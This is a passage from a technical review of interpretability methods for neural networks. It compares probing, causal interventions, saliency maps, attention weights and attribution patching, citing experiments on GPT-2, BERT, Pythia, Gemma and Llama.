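A saliency map of the sentence would probably give high scores to "Mary" and both mentions of "John", but it would not show that the model first detects the repetition and then uses it to redirect attention. A series of probes might recover some of this order by finding information about the repeated name at the second "John" in early layers and at "to" in later ones. But the probes would not show which heads moved the information there or whether the name movers use it.

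Each head has a place in the circuit's sequence, so researchers can predict what should go wrong when they remove it. Without the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers should no longer distinguish between the names, and removing all four from the circuit did leave a logit difference of only 0.24. Removing the three name movers should have destroyed the model's preference for "Mary", but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

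The account also predicts mistakes on new sentences. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the average logit difference fell to 1.23. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that one could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. A saliency map with a high score for the second "John" might have suggested the same test.

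### What survives in larger models

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* and found all the main steps again. The clearest difference was in the negative name mover heads, which lower the logit of the right name in GPT-2 small. The one active head of this kind in GPT-2 medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of the wrong name instead. It contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

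Merullo and colleagues also had the model name the colour of one of three objects described in a text. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same as in the name task. The S-inhibition heads were active but attended to all the colours, including the right one, and so gave no useful signal. The model was right only 49.6% of the time. As a proof of concept, the researchers adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in the name task. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This supports the assigned roles more strongly than another ablation would, because the researchers could use knowledge from one task to predict the effect of an intervention in another.

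In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout their training. Exact patching would have been too slow for so many models, so they searched for circuits with a gradient-based approximation and used path patching to check the types of heads they found. The overall algorithm and the types of heads tended to recur across model sizes, but individual heads sometimes changed roles during training, and larger models had larger circuits. As in GPT-2 medium, the heads that correspond to the negative name movers helped by making the wrong name less likely.

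Newer architectures can make heads harder to separate. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), which measures the name circuit and others across different attention designs, notes that in models with grouped attention, several heads share keys and values. Patching a shared key or value therefore changes all the heads in the group.

Circuits also differ in how easy they are to interpret. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the heads that models need to handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. In Llama 3.2 3B, the heads passed information from word to word in a fairly clear sequence. The necessary circuit in Gemma 3 4B had only two heads, and the heads in Qwen 3 4B were hard to interpret.

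## Is information that can be decoded also used?

A probe may be able to read the tense of a verb from a model's activations even if nothing later in the model depends on that information. Control tasks can't rule this out, because they measure how much a probe has memorised. Interventionists hold that only an experiment on the model can show whether it uses tense. Two studies from 2020 used experiments to test this objection to probing.

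### A property that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task in which a property was useless and then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training examples, so that tense could not help the models choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples of the full data.

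The models predate the widespread use of transformers and turn each sentence into one vector. A probe was then trained to predict tense from that vector, using other sentences in both tenses, so guessing would score 50%. For a model that adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.2% when the model had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.4% when it had been trained on the mixed sample. For one of the recurrent networks, the figures were 78.4% and 80.4%. No verb occurred in both the probe's training and test sentences, so memorised verbs cannot explain the scores.

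Much of the information came from the models' word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% in the adding model and from 74.6% to 63.0% in the recurrent one. A probe can therefore detect information that was in a network before it was trained on its task, as well as information it learned from that training.

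The study shows that a trained model can still encode information its task does not require. The study does not show that the models ignored tense, because Ravichander and colleagues did not intervene on them. The result also applies less directly to a language model such as GPT-2, since almost any property of a text can help predict the next word.

### Removing a property by repeated projection

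Amnesic probing tests use by deleting the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to the last layer of BERT, in these steps:

1. Record the activation $h$ for many words, each labelled with the property, such as its part of speech.
2. Train a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the label from $h$.
3. Subtract from every $h$ the part that the classifier reads.
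4. Train a new classifier on what remains. If it beats the most frequent label by more than one percentage point, subtract again.
5. Pass the final activations to BERT's output layer and count how often it still predicts the right word.

The third step is a projection. If the classifier reads a single direction $w$ of length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

For $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the projection gives $h' = (0, 4)$. The classifier's score, $w \cdot h'$, is now zero for every word. With many labels, $W$ has one row per label, and the projection removes all those directions at once. A new classifier may still predict the property, because the property can also lie along directions that the previous classifier did not use. For the 45 detailed part-of-speech tags, the procedure took 13 rounds and removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

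Deleting that many directions would harm a model whatever they contained, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages. The last two columns show how often BERT predicted the right word. The intact model did so about 94% of the time, because in this experiment its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most frequent label | Directions removed | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
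|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is strong, because removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing grammatical relations did only slightly more damage than removing 738 random directions, so the evidence that BERT uses them is weak. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for detailed parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had evidently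 destroyed other information too.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the information it decodes. This result depends partly on how one scores the probe. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but 86.1% of words share one label, so the probe is only about 7 points more accurate than always guessing that label. Ranking the probes by this gain instead gives a rank correlation of 0.77 with the damage, though six properties are too few to establish much either way.

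Phrase boundaries are the better evidence that information can be decodable without being used. Probes for them beat always guessing the most frequent label by about 25 points, yet removing the boundary information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them in the last. The result also depends on whether the word to be predicted is hidden. When it was hidden, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

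### Inert but readable, causal but hard to read

Recent experiments have found mismatches in both directions between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information it uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects in images. These models cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add an extra token, CLS, that usually supplies the answer. The study patched token activations between pairs of images and trained linear probes for the count at different depths.

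Patching the tokens at the objects had a strong effect on the answer in the middle layers, where the count was hard to decode from them. It had no effect in the final layers, even though the count was then easy to decode from the same tokens. The count became decodable from the CLS token in the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the final layers.

The architecture may explain this. If the model takes its answer from the CLS token, information at an object token matters only while later attention heads can still move it there. After that, the information can't affect the answer, even if a probe can still decode it. In the middle layers, each object token may contribute to a sum without containing the total, so a probe for the total would miss it.

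Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, compared decoding and intervention across models that handle both images and text. For each model, they took the difference between its average activation on text and its average activation on images. They then removed this direction while the model solved problems given only in words. Some problems were spatial, such as following directions on a grid, and others were symbolic, such as evaluating Boolean expressions. Their measure is

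$$\text{selective damage} = \Delta_{\text{symbolic}} - \Delta_{\text{spatial}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in accuracy. In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on Boolean expressions by 5.6, a selective damage of +33.2 points. In BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images, the direction for the understanding route gave −7.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

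Given only an activation's position along the direction, a probe distinguished navigation problems from Boolean ones with 100% accuracy in Chameleon and 73% in BAGEL. The −7.3 points in BAGEL came from removing 30% of the direction across seven layers, whereas the Chameleon intervention removed all of it at a single layer. Removing half of the direction in BAGEL gave a larger change of −10.9 points, which was also not significant.

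Chameleon's result also needs some caution, because part of the damage may be to the form of the answers. Navigation questions have two possible answers, and guessing would beat the model's accuracy both before the intervention (42.0%) and after it (14.4%). Still, none of the 101 random directions tested in Chameleon's early layers matched the effect of the real one. In a further check on those layers, random directions were scaled to remove as much of the activation as the real direction did. They caused an average selective damage of −1.9 points, compared with 15.2 for the real direction.

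A third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed the reverse mismatch. At layer 8, its direction distinguished navigation from Boolean problems with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing the direction lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points, without lowering it on a symbolic task. Accuracy on navigation itself hardly fell, so the probe and the intervention tested different things, and the comparison between them is loose. Zhang and colleagues also point out that almost any probe can tell navigation from Boolean problems by their vocabulary, since one uses "left" and "right" and the other "True" and "False".

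### The right answer inside a wrong one

A probe can sometimes recover an answer that the model fails to give. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assign "apple" to one key, then "banana" to another, with long filler after each. The model had to report the first value. With 256 tokens of filler, it was right 20.0% of the time, and when it was wrong it usually named another candidate word.

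On those errors, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.02 for chance. With twice as much filler, the model was never right, but the probe still scored 0.390. Restating the assignments every 128 tokens raised the model's score with 1,024 tokens of filler from 0 to 399 out of 400, which shows that it could do the task.

After the last layer, the only substantial step left is the unembedding matrix. The right answer must therefore have been present in a form to which this matrix gave too little weight, though not necessarily none. The stored answer may have raised the logit for "apple" while something else raised the logit for "banana" further. The information did not decide the output, but the model may still have used it.

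Karim and colleagues also patched activations from runs that succeeded into runs that failed. Patching late attention layers restored the right answer, while patching late MLPs worked against it. Because these patches replaced the outputs of whole components rather than only the direction the probe had found, they locate the failure but do not test whether that direction has any effect.

### Splitting a probe into features

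A probe's direction may combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* by splitting the direction of a probe into parts. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. The probe was a direction in the residual stream after layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

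Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's. The other used gradients to estimate how strongly the feature affected the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then subtracted groups of 16 features from the residual stream and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Features at the top of both rankings flipped 13.0% of answers, features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6.1%, and random features flipped 1.0%. A group of 54 features from the top of both rankings flipped 26.9%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's own score than the shared features did. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and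 tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with shared features flipping 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

The top features by gradient alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, so selection by gradient does not by itself explain why the shared features did better. The features that contributed most to the probe's score, counting how active each one was as well as its direction, flipped 17.6%, more than any of the other groups. The probe therefore contained useful information about what drives the model, and the mistake was to judge features by its weights alone.

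In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for single neurons, which they define as single coordinates of an attention head's output. They gave five language models a record with a website's name and internet address, and the models had to repeat one of the two. The researchers used ablation to find between one and nine important heads per model, then ranked the neurons inside those heads in two ways. The causal ranking used the drop in the log-probability of the right answer when a neuron was set to zero. The correlational ranking used information gain, the mutual information between the neuron's value, sorted into eight bins, and whether the prompt asks for an item from the record. A neuron scores high on information gain if its bin predicts the kind of prompt well.

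The table shows whether the rankings share the same top neuron, and how well a classifier could recognise the relevant prompts from the top causal neuron alone. The scores are AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random relevant prompt above a random irrelevant one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Same top neuron? | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | Yes | 1.000 | 0.535 |
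| Qwen3 8B | No, but same head | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | No, different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | No, but same head | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | No, but same head | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The same neuron ranked first by causal effect and by classification performance in only one of five models. This is a demanding test, because when several neurons carry the same signal, small differences determine which ranks first. In four models, the neuron with the largest causal effect also classified the original data very well. The exception was Qwen3 8B, where the neuron with the largest effect was about as informative as a random neuron from the same head.

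All of these single-neuron classifiers did at least somewhat worse on new data, while classifiers that used the whole heads scored at least 0.971. Evidently, a causal effect measured on one set of prompts does not guarantee that a neuron's activity will mean the same thing on another.

### What removal does to everything else

Researchers who probe have a reply to amnesic probing: if deleting a property also damages other information, or fails to delete the property, the result says little about use. A small example shows how both can happen. Let $s$ be a property, +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and let $n$ be some unrelated quantity. One neuron holds $s + n$ and another holds $n$. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first and reads $s$ exactly, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Projecting this direction out leaves both neurons with the value

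$$n + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

The property can still be partly decoded, and the second neuron, previously unrelated to number, now carries some of it. Another round of projection would remove the rest of $s$ but would also remove $n$. Deleting the first neuron instead would have removed $s$ and left $n$ intact in the second.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT. Their sentences resembled "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The intervention targeted the number of the subject and was supposed to leave the number of "keys" alone. Separately trained probes checked the altered activations. Completeness is 1 if the check for the subject's number gives the intended result, which is an even split between singular and plural when the aim is removal. Selectivity (in a different sense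 from Hewitt and Liang's) is 1 if the reading for the other noun does not change. Reliability combines them so that a low score on either one pulls it down:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

The table gives the results at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes by repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
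| RLACE | Removes by finding a small subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches singular and plural, using gradients of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Amnesic probing uses INLP. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but pushes each activation to the opposite side of their decision boundaries instead of removing the information, which makes it nearly twice as reliable. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal aims for a representation that does not exist, because every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural. The probes used to check the result were not trained on such activations either, so they may mismeasure what is left after removal. The low scores for removal might therefore partly reflect errors in these probes.

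No method did well everywhere. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The study covers only one model and two properties with two values each, but it gives a good reason to distrust a null result from removal. If INLP leaves much of a property in place, a model whose behavior doesn't change may still be using that property.

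### Directions that do steer the model

The same experiments include some of the best evidence for probes. BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time before any intervention. When AlterRep switched the subject's number at the last layer, accuracy fell almost to zero at most settings, so a direction found by probing controlled which verb form the model chose. In Gemma, removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1% of answers, compared with 0.7% for random features. Removing the 16 shared features, which accounted for two-thirds of that effect, mostly turned "True" into "False" and lowered factual accuracy from 40% to 33%, so the intervention did not make the model honest.

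The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes can still read the state of each square from its activations. Researchers used such probes to edit the activations to match a different board, and the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on that board. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for treating internal states as both decodable and causal. Othello is a favourable case because the legal moves depend on the whole board, so keeping track of it helps a model predict them.

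Researchers can also train a probe to predict the outcome of an intervention. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models write out their reasoning and saved their activations at each step. They patched each saved activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted these labels on unseen questions with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

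They then built a direction for each question by subtracting half the average unsuccessful activation from the average successful one. Turning Llama's activation towards this direction before the model answered raised accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. This comparison favours the method, because sorting the activations requires knowing the right answer. An average direction for a whole task left accuracy at 46%. The probe thus found a pattern that many questions share, but no shared direction produced the right answers.

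Mehrafarin and Konstas chose not to use the probe's weights as a direction. As in the example with $s$ and $n$, a classifier's weights partly serve to cancel noise, so they may not point along the difference between the two classes. An intervention along a probe's weights can therefore fail even when the model uses the property.

### Testing a particular case

High probe accuracy does not show that a model uses the decoded property, as the phrase boundaries in BERT show. Low accuracy does not show that the model doesn't use a state, because the counting models depended on states from which the count was hard to decode. A drop in performance after a property is removed does not show that the model used it if removing random directions does as much harm. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still use the property, because the removal may have been incomplete or the model may have another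 copy.

To settle a case, one needs a probe and an intervention that concern the same property at the same place. Take the earlier probe for stereotypically female and male occupations, which reads GPT-2 small's residual stream at "that" after layer 6. A test of whether the model uses this distinction could go as follows:

1. Find the direction along which the average activations for the two groups of occupations differ, and compare it with the probe's weights.
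2. On new sentences, move each activation along that direction to the value typical of the other group, and leave the rest unchanged.
3. Use separately trained probes to check that the stereotype has switched and that other properties, such as whether the job is in medicine, have not.
4. Measure the change in the logit difference between "she" and "he", and in some unrelated prediction.
5. Repeat with many random directions, moving the activation by the same distance each time.

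The distance matters in the last step because a random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation, so removing it would be too small a change for a fair comparison.

If the logit difference moves towards the other pronoun, and random directions do not move it, the model uses that direction at that point. If the probes used to check the switch still detect the old stereotype, the switch has failed and the test can't show whether the model uses the information. If the switch succeeds but the pronoun stays the same, the model does not depend on this copy of the information for this prediction. It may still depend on another copy, since heads in later layers can attend to the position of "nurse" and copy the information from there again. Repeating the switch at both positions would test for that.

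## Do saliency scores and attention weights predict the effects of interventions?

Unlike a probe's accuracy, a saliency score usually implies something about the effect of an intervention. A high score for "nurse", for example, suggests that changing this word would change the model's prediction, so researchers can check the score by making the change. They have also used a weaker check by testing whether the scores depend at all on what the model has learned.

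### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared the saliency maps of trained image classifiers with those of two kinds of control network. For the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. For the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so it could only guess on new images. If a method gives a control network nearly the same map as the real one, the map can't show what the real network has learned.

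The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps, but they hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. Guided Grad-CAM is the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

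Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar to the original, but the ranking by signed score had about zero correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. For example, in an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, every background pixel is zero, so gradient times input gives it a score of zero whatever the network computes.

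Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results depend on the images. A digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map of the trained network highlights it, and a map of a random network may reasonably do the same. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. Guided backpropagation also passed the tests that used digits with an extra shape beside them and a task of spotting digits with the bottom half missing.

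Yona and Greenfeld retested only one of the two failing methods, used random weights but not shuffled labels, and compared the maps by eye. They show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but someone who applies it to an ordinary photograph of a single object still can't tell from a sensible-looking map whether the network has learned anything. They conclude that the randomisation test is too weak to choose between methods. This seems right, because a score can change when the weights change and still fail to predict an intervention's effect.

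### Same score, opposite behaviour

The scores from integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the change in output from the baseline, a property called completeness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that completeness can make scores useless for predicting the effect of changing the input. To see why, suppose two models rate loan applicants by income alone, and their ratings follow straight lines between the points in the table.

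| Income | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If an applicant's income is 2 and the baseline is 0, any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both models. But a small rise in income would lower the applicant's rating in model A and raise it in model B.

The theorem covers every complete method that is linear. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the whole model. For any two ways the output might depend on a feature near the actual input, such as rising and falling, there are two models that behave in these two ways and for which the method gives the feature the same score. A user who sees only the score therefore can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling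 which behaviour the model has.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to allow different behaviour outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. One can then keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value, as in the table.

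This is a worst case, and trained networks might not behave this way. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

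The theorem still allows several uses of saliency. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input, and most methods describe a linear model correctly. One can also always run the model on many altered inputs, although Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking whether a model depends on ten pixels of a watermark could take about 20,000 runs, even if the output is known to change no faster than the input.

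Complete scores are also correct for the change they describe. In both loan models, moving income from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but this doesn't necessarily predict the effect of moving it from 2 to 3. Likewise, the score of 4.6 for "nurse" was correct for a swap with "man". To predict an intervention's effect, a researcher should therefore use the intended replacement as the baseline.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

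Critics of attention maps pointed to a similar gap between scores and effects. Kadem and Zheng report that Jain and Wallace (2019) found very different attention weights that produced the same predictions as the learned ones, and that Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing highly attended tokens often made little difference.

The second finding is stronger evidence than the first against treating attention weights as explanations. If other attention weights would have led to the same answer, the learned weights are not the only possible explanation of it, but the model may still have used them to reach it. If removing what a head attends to doesn't change the prediction, the large weight is at least not evidence that the prediction depended on what was removed.

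Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to a human reader, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes. If a film-review classifier attends to "dreadful", its attention weights provide a plausible explanation of its negative verdict, but that explanation is faithful only if the verdict depends on the information the model takes from that word. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, since a model may use a method that no person would have thought of. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test by removing heads.

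Kadem and Zheng also describe two tests of faithfulness. Removing the parts an explanation marks as important should hurt performance, and removing the others should hardly affect it. They warn that both tests rely on the parts acting independently. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers barely lowered the logit difference because backup heads compensated, so a correct explanation of the intact model would fail the first test.

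Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, studied three StarCoder2 code-writing models as they filled in missing pieces of Java programs. They sorted each head's attention patterns into groups with similar shapes, then trained a classifier to predict from these groups alone whether the model's answer would be right. The classifier was correct 55% to 70% of the time on data where half of the model's answers were right. They used Shapley values to measure how much each head contributed to the classifier's predictions, then set the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring heads to zero.

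Removing a few of these heads improved the models. At predicting the end of a line, the largest model gained a net 271 correct answers on 2,000 examples. Removing too many made the models much worse. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, every previously correct answer became wrong once between 100 and 400 heads were removed, depending on the task and the group removed. Removing random heads caused only a gradual decline.

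Attention patterns helped to find heads that matter, but they did not predict what removing those heads would do. Removing a few heads whose patterns indicated a correct answer also improved performance, although one would expect it to do harm. The size of the gain also depends on the sample, in which the model had originally been wrong half the time. On code that a model usually completes correctly, removing heads can fix fewer mistakes and spoil more correct answers.

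### A saliency formula for patching

Researchers who intervene on components also use gradients, because patching every head and neuron separately is slow. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the results instead. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure as a function of one component's activation $a$, with everything after it free to respond. Patching replaces $a$ with $a'$, the component's activation on the other prompt. Close to $a$, a linear function approximates $M$, so

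$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input, with the activation in place of the input and $a'$ as the baseline. One backward pass gives the gradient for all components. Taking the gradient in the clean run estimates each component's noising effect, and taking it in the corrupted run estimates its denoising effect.

The estimate is poor when the output curves between $a$ and $a'$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the output depends on it through the function from the discussion of integrated gradients:

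$$M(a) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a)$$

The true effect is 1 in both directions. But the slope is 0 at $a = 2$, so the noising estimate is 0, as if the neuron had no effect. The slope is 1 at $a = 0$, so the denoising estimate is 2, twice the true effect.

*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. The first is when attention is saturated. If a head chooses between two positions and one score is 10 higher than the other, the higher-scoring position gets 99.995% of the attention and the gradient is nearly zero. Swapping the two scores would move almost all the attention to the other position, but the linear estimate predicts a shift of less than 0.1 percentage points. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the later steps fixes this. The second is when a component's large positive and negative effects nearly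 cancel, so a small error in estimating either can hide the net effect. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass makes such components easier to detect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large the errors are and tried to correct them. They trace most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang therefore add the next term of the Taylor series, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$:

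$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla M(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

They also tried splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of all measured effects. "Names" refers to sentences like the one about Mary and John. A dash means the calculation would have taken too long.

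| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

These errors can change which heads a researcher notices. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, one of the two previous token heads in the circuit for names, ranked seventh by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. The correction raised it to 12th. On Pythia, however, a single correction overshot and made the estimates much worse.

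The remaining errors are puzzling because integrating the gradient while changing a single component from $a$ to $a'$ should approach the exact effect of the patch as the number of steps grows. Yet on Pythia, integrated gradients had an error of 18.8% with about 40 steps, no better than with ten. The five-step correction is a different calculation, but it ends with nearly the same error as integrated gradients on both Pythia and Gemma. This suggests that part of the error comes from something other than curvature, such as a mismatch between the estimate and the experiment it is supposed to match. Both methods also have a practical drawback, because they need extra backward passes for each component, while patching the component takes a single forward pass.

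### Frozen factors and halved products

Relevance patching (*RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Like earlier relevance rules for transformers, it treats attention weights and the scale in layer normalisation as constants. It also holds constant the factor by which an activation function multiplies its input, and it halves the gradient where the model multiplies two activations together.

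In the example above, the function turns an activation of 2 into 1, so the frozen factor is one half. The estimated effect of changing the activation from 2 to 0 is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is correct. In effect, RelP replaces the function's slope at a point with the slope of a straight line from that point to the origin.

Halving the gradient prevents double counting when a component feeds both factors of a product. Suppose the component has activation $a$ and the output is $2a \times 3a = 6a^2$. At $a = 1$, setting $a$ to 0 reduces the output from 6 to 0. The gradient is 12, so attribution patching predicts a change of 12, while halving the gradient gives the correct 6. This is common in newer models, where both factors of a neuron's activation depend on the same residual stream.

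Both rules predict the effect exactly here because the new value is zero. If the neuron in the first example changed from 2 to 1, the output would stay the same. The plain gradient would predict this correctly, but RelP would predict a change of one half. The rules therefore aren't guaranteed to improve the estimate for every patch, and the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of sentences about names. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and the right rules for RelP depend on the model's architecture. Zhang and Wang did not include RelP in their comparison, so it is unclear how RelP compares with their corrections.

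Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared RelP with integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose between singular and plural verbs after sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". Each method scored the neurons on 300 pairs of openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. On 40 new pairs, the researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They also tried replacing only the activations of the highest-scoring neurons. They made these changes in the original model, without frozen factors or halved products.

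About 200 neurons selected by RelP were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing them removed almost all of it. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. RelP was better in almost every setting, though not for sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream. The comparison tests whether the scores select the right group of neurons, not whether each neuron's score matches the effect of patching it.

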